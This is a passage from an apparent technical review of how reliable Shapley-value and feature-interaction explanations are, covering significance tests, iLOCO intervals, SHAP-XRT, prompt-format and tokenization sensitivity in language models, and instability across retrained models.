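Some claims are about rank, for example that age and postcode form the strongest pair. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top-ranked feature really has the highest score. Their p-value is conditional on that feature having ranked first, so it accounts for the selection. If the second-ranked feature is the hardest to rule out, the gap between the two scores must exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference to be significant at the 5% level, however many other features there are.

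Suppose two pairs score 0.30 and 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.03. The standard error of the difference is 0.042, so the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. If the estimated gap stayed the same, reaching 1.96 standard errors would take about 2.8 times as many queries. To verify further ranks, the procedure moves down the list until a test fails. With tests at the 5% level, the whole verified part of the ranking is correct with at least 95% probability.

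Goldwasser and Hooker tested this on single-feature Shapley values for neural networks trained on five tabular datasets. They explained 30 inputs per dataset, with 50 runs each. The error rate stayed at or below the chosen level in all 60 combinations of dataset, estimator, procedure and significance level. The method tended to verify more ranks than a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But at the 5% level, it could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs.

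The procedure assumes that the scores are independent, normally distributed and unbiased, with known variances. It could work for interaction scores from an unbiased estimator, but the paper did not test this. Scores that share queries have correlated errors, so computing the difference between the two pairs in each batch and taking the standard error from those differences would be safer. This would not remove proxy bias. No number of queries can rank pairs with equal true scores, such as the six pairs in the four-player example.

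An analyst also cannot simply keep sampling until the test succeeds, because repeated testing inflates the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a sequential version of the test that accounts for this, but it needs stronger evidence. With Kernel SHAP, the sequential test failed to verify the full order of the top five features in nine of ten settings.

### iLOCO intervals for interactions

iLOCO measures whether two features are more useful together than separately for predicting the outcome. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, train one model on all the features, one without feature j, one without feature k and one without either. If Δ is the increase in prediction error after removing features, then

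iLOCO(j, k) = Δ(j) + Δ(k) − Δ(j, k)

If j and k matter only in combination, removing either one does as much damage as removing both, so the score is positive. If j and k are near-copies, removing one does little damage but removing both does a lot, so the score is negative.

The simpler version trains the models on half the data, calculates the score for each row of the other half, and builds an ordinary confidence interval from the average and spread of these scores. The guarantee holds for large test sets if the rows are independent and extreme values are not too common. The interval does not require a particular kind of model or data distribution, but calculating it for every pair of 20 features requires training 211 models.

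A faster version trains thousands of small models on random subsets of rows and columns, then reuses them for every pair. It requires bounded differences between the small models' predictions, sufficiently small subsets and enough models. It also applies only to ensembles built this way.

In simulations with a pair that did not interact, the faster version's 90% intervals contained the target slightly more than 90% of the time. The data-splitting version reached 90% once the sample was large enough. Because the simulations were repeated only 50 times, these coverage estimates are precise only to within about eight percentage points.

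Little and colleagues also compared iLOCO with FSII on data containing an interaction among three features. FSII ranked one particular pair of these features first about a quarter of the time. They interpret this as poor calibration, but it probably reflects how FSII divides the effect among the pairs, since three pairs with equal shares would each rank first about a third of the time.

Their analysis of car ratings has 15 yes-or-no columns, which make 105 pairs. If each pair gets its own 90% interval, about ten pairs would appear significant even if none interacted. One of the strongest pairs they report is "4 doors" and "5+ doors", two categories of the same feature, so it does not show that two different features work together.

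They say these separate intervals control the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their targets. This guarantee holds when the report includes every interval. Their second example shows 40 of the 19,900 possible pairs of cocktail ingredients, and the guarantee would not hold if they chose those pairs because of their high scores.

iLOCO intervals can't be attached to Shapley interaction scores, because they measure the change in prediction error across a population after retraining. An auditor needs the training data and outcomes to calculate them. They could show that age and postcode jointly help to predict default, but not that the lender's model combined them when it rejected an applicant.

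### SHAP-XRT tests of Shapley terms

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, connect the individual terms of a Shapley value to hypothesis tests. For a feature j and a coalition C, the null hypothesis is that adding j's actual value to C does not change the distribution of the model's output. The procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the applicant's values for C and j, draw the other features from their conditional distribution, and record the model's output.
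2. Repeat this K times while keeping only C, so that j is random as well.
3. Count how many of these K outputs are at least as high as the first, add 1, and divide by K + 1 to get the p-value.

The p-value is valid for any sample size and any model, as long as the draws come from the correct conditional distribution. The test therefore shares the drawbacks of conditional masking, including significant results for correlated features that the model ignores.

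The paper proves that, for outputs between 0 and 1 and a large K, the expected p-value is at most 1 − γ, where γ is the average amount that j adds to C. This guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05 only if γ exceeds 0.95. Between −0.22 and 0.95, γ alone is not enough to predict the test's result. A full Shapley value has to reach about 0.975, but in the paper's example the values for a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height are 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, so the theorem supports no claim about any of them. Running the tests directly could still give significant results.

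Statistical significance is also weak evidence that γ is large. If the test compares averages of many outputs instead of single outputs, even a tiny positive γ produces the smallest possible p-value, 1 / (K + 1), once each average includes enough outputs. Because no p-value can fall below this minimum, passing a Bonferroni correction for 1,330 tests requires K to be at least 26,599 in each test.

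SHAP-XRT does not test interactions, because it compares the output distributions with and without one feature, whereas a pair's discrete derivative combines four values of v. Adding two features to C as a single unit would test whether they matter jointly, but features with purely additive effects could also pass.

### What a report should disclose

Readers need the following information to interpret an interval or a list of significant interactions:

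- whether the interval is for one prediction, a population average or a training procedure
- the estimator, the query budget and any known source of bias, such as a proxy without a residual correction
- the number of runs or batches behind the standard error, whether they used new background rows, and who chose the seeds
- the number of sets scored, including those left out of the report
- the null hypothesis, the correction for multiple testing and the rule for stopping
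- how the analyst chose the sets shown, and whether their scores come from separate queries.

For example, a report could state that age and postcode have an SII of 0.30 in log-odds for one applicant, with a standard error of 0.02 from 20 batches of 500 queries. It would also state that the pair was one of five sets chosen from 1,330 using separate queries, and that the 95% interval, corrected for testing five sets, is 0.24 to 0.36.

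## Paraphrases, formatting changes and retokenization

A confidence interval for a score applies to one fixed input. For a language model, that input includes every capital letter, space and line break around the words the analyst is explaining. Changing any of them changes the value function, so even exact scores can change when a reader would see no difference in the question.

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, later updated with newer models), Mohammadi asked four language models to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered that probability from 0.915 to 0.593 in Google's Gemma 4 12B. Mohammadi picked these two cases as illustrations, but extra blank lines also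 moved the log-odds on all 16 versions of the flight question in three of the four models. The probabilities came directly from the models, so sampling noise does not explain these changes. If the output for the fully masked prompt stays the same, at least one score must change to satisfy efficiency.

### Fifty models and five templates

Qin and colleagues measured how much interactions change when only the format of a question changes. They ran 50 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science) and MMLU (many academic subjects). They put each question in the original template and in four variants, which used capitals ("ANSWERS"), double colons, both, or "A)" instead of "A.".

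When two templates led to different answers, about half of the salient interactions changed sign. Another 42.6% to 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable. In the paper's case studies, 60% to 80% of salient interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, and most were also unstable in the full data.

Two unrelated sets of scores would also disagree in sign about half the time. However, the paper's main metric includes groups that are salient under only one template, so it counts a change from 0.12 to −0.003 as a change of sign. A rate of about half therefore doesn't mean that half of the strong effects became equally strong in the opposite direction.

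### How the metric works

The metric is called Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, or IPS. For a group that scores a under one template and b under another, it is

|a − b| / ( (|a| + |b|) / 2 )

IPS averages this over all groups that are salient under at least one of the two templates, then over pairs of templates and over questions. In one example, the score for the group "lay, eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, which gives 0.03. A score that doubles gives 0.67, and one that triples gives 1. The maximum is 2, which occurs whenever the signs differ or one score is zero, so a change from 0.9 to −0.9 counts the same as one from 0.11 to −0.001.

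The models' average IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average is large, equivalent to every interaction keeping its sign but changing by a factor of about 4.5.

The paper gives no reference value for unrelated scores, but a simple example provides a rough one. If each group scores 0.2 under one template and 0.02 under the other, with a random sign, half the groups contribute 2 and half 1.64, for an average of 1.82. The least stable models are not far below that.

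Qin and colleagues identify four factors that go with lower IPS. The table gives examples of three of them from the ARC results.

| Comparison | Higher IPS | Lower IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before and after instruction tuning | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 and 72 billion parameters | 1.684 | 1.268 |
| Qwen3-Instruct, mixture-of-experts and dense | 1.580 | 1.483 |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, while a dense model uses all of them. The two models in the last row use similar numbers of parameters per token (3 and 4 billion), so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

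The fourth factor is adding worked examples to the prompt. For most models, the first example lowered IPS the most. But the prompts with examples also include an instruction to answer with a single letter, which the five basic templates do not, so this instruction may account for part of the drop.

Models with a higher IPS also tended to change their answers more often, which supports the metric. Qin and colleagues also criticize simpler measures, based on how far a model's internal activations move, for often rating the base model as more stable than its instruction-tuned version. This is a weaker argument for IPS because it assumes that instruction tuning improves stability, which is one of the findings IPS is supposed to establish.

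### Extraction, rescaling and thresholds

The researchers fitted the AND-OR split separately for each prompt and don't report repeating the extraction on an unchanged prompt. The results therefore don't separate the effect of the format from variation in the fitting, which was large when Chen and colleagues tested it on BERT.

A control would take little extra compute, because the model outputs for the unchanged prompt already exist. If two fits to these same outputs gave an IPS of 0.1, nearly all the reported instability would come from the templates, but if they gave 1.2, much of it could come from the fitting. Comparisons between models are safer than the absolute values because every model went through the same procedure, but the fitting could still be less repeatable for some models than for others.

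Rescaling each prompt's absolute scores to run from 0 to 1 can also create apparent changes. Suppose one group has an unscaled score of 0.6 under both templates, while the largest score rises from 2 to 5 and the smallest is zero. The group's rescaled score falls from 0.30 to 0.12, so it counts as unstable and adds 0.86 to the average, although its effect did not change. Rescaling can also hide real changes. If every score doubled, IPS would be 0. Rescaling cannot reverse a sign, so it does not explain the sign changes.

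The ranking of models barely depends on the threshold for salience, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 across 16 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20. The IPS values themselves depend on it more. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 lowered the IPS of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 1.328 to 1.222 but raised that of Mistral-7B-v0.3 from 1.720 to 1.779. This suggests that larger interactions are more stable than smaller ones in the Qwen model but not in the Mistral model.

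The mask token also varied between models. In the Qwen3 series, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models used an image padding token, while the 4- and 32-billion-parameter models used an end-of-text token. The 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model is the only one in its series with a higher IPS than the next smaller model (1.499 against 1.484). The different mask token may be the reason, but there isn't enough data to tell.

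### Why large groups were least stable

Qin and colleagues divided interactions into three bands by order, the number of words involved. For a 13-word question, the bands are up to four words, five to eight, and nine or more. The largest interactions were the least stable. The four factors mainly stabilised the smallest interactions and had little effect on the largest. The researchers conclude that language models' representations of complex patterns are unstable.

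Noise building up in Möbius coefficients could produce the same result. If a format change shifted the output for every coalition by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 in log-odds, a nine-word group's coefficient would typically shift by about 1.13, compared with 0.10 for a pair. Unless the real effects of large groups are proportionally larger, their scores will be mostly noise. This would also explain why better models do not stabilise these scores much. The AND-OR fit can absorb some of the noise, so these figures are only rough estimates.

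SII is much less sensitive to such shifts. Real format changes probably shift many outputs similarly, and an identical shift for every coalition changes neither kind of score. The published IPS values therefore cannot be converted into an expected change in SII, STII or FSII.

### Paraphrases and reordered instructions

A further test, mainly with models from the Llama-2 family, used Dolly-15k, a collection of instructions for open-ended tasks. One prompt asks the model to identify "characters from The X-Files who are bald or balding" in a list of names. The paraphrase asks it to select "figures from The X-Files that are losing their hair or bald". Another version keeps the original phrases but reorders them. The same four factors were again associated with greater stability, mostly for small groups.

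Unlike a format change, a paraphrase changes the players themselves. To compare scores, the analyst has to match "bald or balding" with "losing their hair or bald", and the paper does not explain how players were matched. A poor match would look like instability. The reordered prompts are easier to interpret because each phrase has an exact counterpart.

### Splitting a word into tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Qin and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens and Qwen3-8B treats it as one. If the players are tokens, the number of players depends on the model, and the scores depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

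Suppose two words have a joint effect of 1 and no separate effects. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one word is then split into two tokens and the effect requires both, all three tokens must be present, so each gets 1/3. The split word's total rises to 2/3 and the other word's value falls to 1/3, although the model may treat the sentence exactly as before.

The interaction also changes, because the pair's Möbius coefficient of 1 moves to a triple and every pair now has a coefficient of 0. Under SII, the two pieces of the split word also get an interaction of 1/2 with each other. The table shows the totals from adding up the pieces' scores. The last three columns are for a report that includes no interactions larger than pairs, and they add up the scores of all pairs with one piece from each word.

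| Tokens in each word | Shapley value, word 1 | Shapley value, word 2 | SII | FSII | STII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 and 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/3 | 6/5 | 2/3 |

If either piece alone is enough for the model to recognise the word, the single-word scores move the other way. Each piece has a Shapley value of 1/6, so the split word's total is 1/3 and the other word gets 2/3. An analyst cannot correct the scores by counting tokens without knowing how the pieces work together.

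Adding up token scores is nevertheless a natural way to score longer passages. *TokenShapley* (2025) does this to measure how much a sentence in the prompt contributed to a model's response, summing over both the sentence's tokens and the response's tokens. Linearity justifies the sum over response tokens, because the output being explained is a sum. No similar property justifies the sum over the sentence's tokens, and their total can differ from the score the sentence would get if it were treated as a single player.

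Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured the size, but not the sign, of pairwise interactions between tokens in several older language models. In English, German and Turkish text, neighbouring tokens from the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general. They suggest this is because the model can often infer a missing piece from the rest of the word. This resembles the case in which either piece is enough, although a measure without signs cannot confirm it. Tokens within idioms often interacted more strongly than average.

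### How much a split changes the output

The calculation above assumes that the model treats the split word as before, which is often not quite true. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested all 526 ways of splitting one token in two across twenty sentences, without changing the text. They used the base version of OLMo-2-7B and recorded how each split changed the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) on a fixed continuation.

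The median change was an increase of 0.11 nats, which makes the continuation about 10% less likely. In 39.2% of cases, the split made it more likely. The largest increase was 4.02 nats, from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er", which cut the probability to about 1/56 of its original value. When words that were nearly certain or nearly impossible in context were excluded, the median was similar for Wikipedia text (0.13) and higher for computer code (0.29).

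The damaging splits are hard to predict. Seven features, including the length and frequency of the token, explained only about 3% of the variance beyond the differences between sentences.

These experiments measured outputs, not interaction scores. If the fully masked output is known, the efficiency axiom determines how much the total of the scores must change, but not which scores change. Ordinary users also can't choose how a text is split into tokens, because the software always splits the same text the same way. A typing error, a capital letter or a switch to another model can still change the split.

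### Words and phrases as players

The obvious remedy is to mask all the tokens of a word together. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that the definition of a Shapley value allows a group of tokens to be one player. In the example above, each word would keep its value of 1/2 however many tokens it had. Both Mohammadi and Qin and colleagues use words as players so that the players can be the same for different models. Any remaining change in the scores comes from the model's outputs.

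Using phrases as players reduces their number further and can make masked text more natural. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explains a sentence about strong quarterly earnings by replacing "earnings" with "financial statement" and "for this quarter" with "for this year", and by deleting "strong". Most of the resulting sentences are close to ordinary English. The single-player scores are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

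The choice of grouping then also affects the result. Mohammadi used the model Qwen 3.8 27B to measure how much of the total absolute Shapley value went to the prices and travel times in the flight question. The median share was 19.1% with 49 separate players. It rose to 40.8% with ten phrases as players, partly because each price or time shared a player with the words around it. It was 64.7% when the four prices and times were separate players and everything else was merged into one. Merging lets positive and negative contributions cancel within a player, which shrinks the merged player's share.

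If "green hand" is one player, the explanation also cannot show that the two words interact. An audited party could merge a word that reveals gender with a neutral neighbour, and any interaction between them would disappear from the report. Whole words are a reasonable default for an audit. Phrases are easier to defend if the auditor chooses them before seeing any scores and checks a few important ones word by word.

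### Bounds for small changes

For numerical inputs, there are mathematical limits on how far a small change can move the scores. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. For the Shapley values of d features under baseline or marginal masking, they prove that

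‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

The double bars mean straight-line distance. If a credit model has 16 columns and L is 0.5, changing an applicant's data by a distance of 0.1 moves the list of Shapley values by at most 2 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Any single Shapley value moves by at most 0.1.

The paper does not cover interactions, but its first step also applies to them. That step limits the change in any coalition's output to L × ‖x − x′‖, which is 0.05 here. Each discrete derivative combines four outputs for a pair and eight for a triple, so under SII or the Banzhaf index a pair's score can change by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and a triple's by at most 0.4. The bound therefore does not guarantee that a pair scoring 0.15 will keep its sign.

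Conditional masking weakens the guarantee, because changing one feature also changes the likely values of the masked ones. In the bound, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M limits how quickly the conditional distribution can change. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5, the formula in the paper gives M = 0.58. With B = 1 and L = 0.5, the bound is 3.3 times as large as under marginal masking, and at a correlation of 0.99 about 21 times as large.

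Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative because they depend on the model's worst behaviour across all inputs. They also found that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training and tends to reduce L, made Shapley values more stable under small input changes.

These bounds are not useful for prompts, because "Answers" and "ANSWERS" have no natural distance between them and splitting a token changes the number of inputs. A format change is simpler to treat as a change in v. If no masked output changes by more than D, a pair's SII changes by at most 4D. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence that D is small, because it reflects only one of the 2^n outputs.

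### When a changed explanation is correct

Suppose a model outputs 1 under one template only if two words are both present, but under another template if either word is present. Otherwise it outputs 0. With both words present, the output is 1 under both templates. Each word also has a Shapley value of 1/2 under both, but the pair's interaction changes from 1 to −1. Both interaction values are correct, because the model responds differently under the two templates when one word is missing.

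Repeating the extraction on the unchanged prompt can rule out noise, and keeping the same words as players can rule out tokenization effects. If the scores still differ, v has changed. The change may matter only for masked inputs that no user would write, so the auditor should also test it on natural text. For the question about which animal does not lay eggs, the auditor could delete "NOT" under both templates and compare how far the log-odds of "dogs" fall. If they fall by similar amounts, the change in the score of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" probably reflects the model's behaviour on masked text more than its handling of the question.

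Another approach is to treat the wording changes as players. Mohammadi used ten small edits to the flight question, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option", and a $150 increase in the price of the cheaper flight as the eleventh player. All 2,048 coalitions are complete questions that a person could have written, so no masking is necessary. For Muse Glimmer, the price increase lowered the log-odds of choosing that flight by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. The difference of 0.75 is an interaction between the price and the wording.

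Some effects changed direction depending on the rest of the prompt's wording. In the original prompt, writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Across all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits, adding "only" raised that probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. The explanation that "only" favoured the cheaper flight would therefore be correct for the original prompt but false for about two-thirds of the other wordings.

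## Retrained and equally accurate models

Retraining a model also gives it a new v, even if the data, the code and the accuracy stay the same. Most training programs start from random weights or shuffle the data, so each training seed produces a different model. A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's. An exact explanation of one model in the set may be wrong for the others.

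### The product of two features or the square of one

Suppose x1 and x2 are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The outcome is x1² plus noise with variance 1. The table compares three models for an applicant whose features both equal 2, using a baseline of 0.

| Model | Variance explained | Prediction | Shapley values of x1 and x2 | Interaction of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
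| x1² | 66.7% | 4 | 4, 0 | 0 |
| x1 × x2 | 66.0% | 4 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 2x1² − x1 × x2 | 66.0% | 4 | 6, −2 | −4 |

The models are almost equally accurate because x1 and x2 are nearly equal for almost everyone. The second and third models' predictions typically differ from the first's by 0.14, a tenth of the predictions' standard deviation. But masking one feature creates an input where x1 and x2 are very different, and the models disagree on such inputs.

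With conditional masking, the pair's scores would be nearly the same across the models (−2.94, −2.93 and −2.95), because it only uses realistic inputs, on which the models nearly agree. However, these scores mostly reflect the correlation in the data.

### Changing only the training seed

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varying only the starting weights. They kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy. The outputs of these networks were almost identical, differing by an average distance of 0.002 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in most cases their explanations still varied widely. One of the five explanation methods tested was Kernel SHAP. Its scores for the news articles also varied noticeably between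 repeated runs on the same network, so some of the variation between networks there is probably sampling error.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, separated the two sources, much as the dual-seed protocol does. They ranked the 30 features of a breast cancer dataset by average absolute SHAP value and called a pair of features unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of comparisons. Changing the background sample for one neural network made 11% of pairs unstable, while training 20 networks made 87% unstable. Different test data may account for part of this. With boosted trees, using the same test data for every model lowered the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

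In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) used simulated data with known effects and found that correlation between features was the main reason SHAP misstated the effects' direction or relative strength. High accuracy was necessary for a correct explanation but did not guarantee one. Agreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a better sign of correctness than agreement between their predictions. Comparing explanations is a useful check on claims about the data, but it cannot show whether an explanation correctly describes the particular model a lender uses.

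### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of single features can have all three of the following properties when some features are collinear (strongly correlated) and equally accurate models put them in opposite orders:

- Faithful: if feature j has a higher importance score than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
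- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The importance scores are non-negative and describe a whole model, like the average absolute SHAP value. "Complete" here is unrelated to the efficiency property.

For the proof, suppose income is more important than the debt-to-income ratio in model A, and less important in model B. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say income above the ratio. Stability then requires the same order for model B, but faithfulness to B requires the opposite.

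As written, the definitions conflict even without completeness. Faithfulness to A requires ranking income first and faithfulness to B requires ranking the debt ratio first, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. Completeness matters only if "faithful" means that a ranking never contradicts a model, which allows ties. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker meaning when they recommend ties as the solution. With it, any two of the three properties are compatible.

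The theorem assumes that models A and B exist. They do if two features play interchangeable roles in the data, because swapping them in one model produces another with the same accuracy and the opposite order. If the training program also treats the two features alike, each order should occur about half the time.

Two highly correlated features can still keep a stable order if their importance differs. Among 50 boosted-tree models of the breast cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of comparisons. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance changed order in only 2%.

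### Averaging and ties

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains M models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. It reports two features as tied if the average difference in their importance is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This test is necessary because averages over a finite number of models are almost never exactly equal. With only a few models, the test will also report ties between features whose importance differs.

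Let Δ be the true average difference in importance and σ the standard deviation of that difference across models. Keeping the probability of a wrong order at or below 5% takes about

M = 2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two breast cancer features with a correlation of 0.98, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120. The order of these two still changed in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The reported rate for averages of 50 models is zero, but this is probably an artefact, since the researchers had trained only 50 models and there is only one way to average all of them.

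DASH describes what a training procedure tends to produce, so it can misdescribe the model in use. Caraker and colleagues suggest that if income and the debt ratio are tied, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that both were the main reasons. That explanation would be false if the lender's model relied only on income.

The paper also describes a single-model fairness audit as a coin flip when a proxy for a protected attribute is collinear with another feature of similar importance. That description is accurate for conclusions about what retraining would produce, but an auditor who computes exact scores for the deployed model can still rank that model's features correctly.

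An earlier remedy, from *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2023), keeps only what all the good models agree on. This gives a partial order, in which some features remain unranked. For the three models in the table, the rule would leave the sign of the pair's interaction undecided. Averaging the signed scores instead would give 0, which could look like evidence that the features do not interact.

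### From single features to pairs

The proof requires only a list of scored items and two models that rank two of the items in opposite orders, so the items can also be pairs of features. Suppose x1 and x2 are interchangeable, and one model combines x1 with a third feature, z. Swapping x1 and x2 gives an equally accurate model that combines x2 with z. No single ranking of the pairs (x1, z) and (x2, z) can then be faithful to both models.

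This swap doesn't affect the score of the pair (x1, x2), so the conflict must come from models like those in the table. If each of those models also contained an unrelated pair effect of size 2, (x1, x2) would rank above that pair in the model x1 × x2 and below it in the model x1².

The quantitative results are harder to extend to interactions. The formulas for boosted trees depend on how often trees split on each feature, which does not measure interaction. Caraker and colleagues also note that interactions between groups of correlated features can violate two of their assumptions. Applying the remedy to pairs would require retraining models and measuring how often pairs change order. Interaction scores also have signs, so a report of them would need to show their spread as well as an average.

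### How far interaction scores can range

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, measured the range of interaction scores among models of similar accuracy. Their score is the increase in prediction error from scrambling two features together, minus the sum of the increases from scrambling each separately, so it is not a Shapley score.

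The researchers used data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending from six features. Starting from one trained network, a greedy search multiplied the input columns by constants, moving the constants away from 1 until the error rose by more than 0.05. For comparison, they also trained networks with different seeds. Three of the 15 feature pairs are shown here.

| Pair | Range from greedy search | Range from different seeds |
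|---|---|---|
| Age, race | −0.0009 to 0.0021 | −0.000008 to 0.000006 |
| Race, current charge | −0.0072 to 0.0022 | −0.000019 to 0.000014 |
| Gender, current charge | −0.0136 to 0.0037 | −0.000020 to 0.000016 |

With both methods, the range included zero for all 15 pairs. The greedy ranges were about 80 to 480 times as wide as those from retraining, so retraining with a few seeds can greatly understate how much the scores could vary. Other interactions could also offset reduced reliance on one interaction. For example, interactions involving the current charge could compensate for a weaker interaction between prior offences and juvenile crime.

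However, the tolerance of 0.05 was more than three times the largest absolute interaction score, so models could lose more accuracy than any of these interactions accounted for. With a smaller tolerance, the scores of some pairs might have had the same sign in all the models.

The search can also miss models. If it started from x1², multiplying the columns by constants could never produce x1 × x2, and the pair's range would be exactly zero. This example contradicts Li and colleagues' argument that rescaled inputs can stand in for any model in the set. Under squared error, the score can also be nonzero even for the purely additive model x1 + x2 if the features are correlated.

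Checking every possible model is impractical because ten yes-or-no features alone allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four, as *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) notes. Li, Barnard and Deng, who wrote the paper, instead sample models with a method that covers interactions as well as single features. They argue that a good sampler should work with any type of model and avoid returning models with identical explanations.

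### Fine-tuning language models with different seeds

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a small, older language model on each of several text classification datasets. The random seed controlled the order of the training data, which neurons were switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final layer. They compared only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only on texts that all of these models labeled the same way.

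They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives each token a score but is not a Shapley method. Relevance propagation has no sampling noise, so any differences between the models' scores came from training. Their stability measure is the average correlation between one model's scores and the mean scores of the others.

When the classes differed only in whether a sentence contained "John" or "James", the correlation was close to 1, and shuffling the words lowered it slightly. In another test, the second class was defined by the absence of "John". The correlation for its texts was about 0.7, perhaps because there was no distinctive word to highlight. These are correlations with a mean, which are higher than correlations between individual models. If each explanation is a common part plus independent variation, a correlation of 0.7 with the mean corresponds to only about 0.5 between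 two models.

The largest differences were between tasks. Explanations were more stable for distinguishing astrophysics from mathematics abstracts than for distinguishing news from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the second task depends more on relations between words. If so, interaction scores might be especially unstable for that task, but they did not measure these scores. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights, so models pre-trained separately could differ more.

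### Interactions shared between language models

Lou and colleagues compared AND and OR interactions across separately released open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and treated ten words of each prompt as players. For each pair of models, they explained a next token that both ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient and had the same sign in both models.

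There were between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 non-shared ones. The shared interactions tended to be stronger and of lower order, and their positive and negative effects cancelled less. The researchers added up the effects in each group and divided the absolute value of the shared total by the sum of the two absolute totals. This ratio was 61% to 77% among the more advanced models. This range includes comparisons across model families, although one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, is a fine-tuned LLaMA model.

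Lou and colleagues infer that non-shared interactions behave like noise. The earlier work they cite, which links mutually cancelling interactions to overfitting, gives this inference some support. But several of the patterns would also appear if models selected interactions at random.

The counts add up to 80 at both ends of the ranges, probably because only the 80 strongest interactions from each model were kept. Ten words form 1,023 groups, each with a possible AND and OR interaction, which makes 2,046 possible interactions. Two random selections of 80 would have about three in common, and half of those would match in sign. Two shared interactions are therefore no more than we would expect by chance, while 22 are far more than chance would produce.

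Two models are also more likely to share low-order interactions by chance, because there are fewer small groups to choose from. Ten words form 45 pairs but 252 groups of five. If two models each selected 20 pairs and 20 groups of five at random, they would have about nine pairs in common but fewer than two groups of five. Interactions also tend to cancel more when there are more of them. With random signs and equal sizes, the net effect of ten interactions averages about 25% of their total size, compared with about 10% for 70 interactions. Choosing a token that both models rank highly also makes the shared effects more likely to be positive.

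Even strong cancellation would not mean that an interaction is noise. In the three-word game, reproducing the output requires the negative coefficient as much as the positive ones. Similarly, the model x1 × x2 has an interaction of 4 that the model x1² lacks, but this interaction exactly describes the first model's behavior.

A better test would extract the interactions twice from the same model. The low overlap that Chen and colleagues found with BERT suggests that some non-shared interactions could be products of the fitting. Non-shared interactions that reappear in the second extraction would be real differences between models, and an auditor should keep them. For example, if only one lender's model combines gender with occupation, that interaction is non-shared by definition.

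## Explanations that hide a sensitive feature

The models x1² and x1 × x2 happened to have similar accuracy but different explanations. An audited party can create this situation deliberately to hide its model's reliance on a sensitive feature. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) counts this vulnerability among the most significant findings in its field.

### Same decisions, different scores

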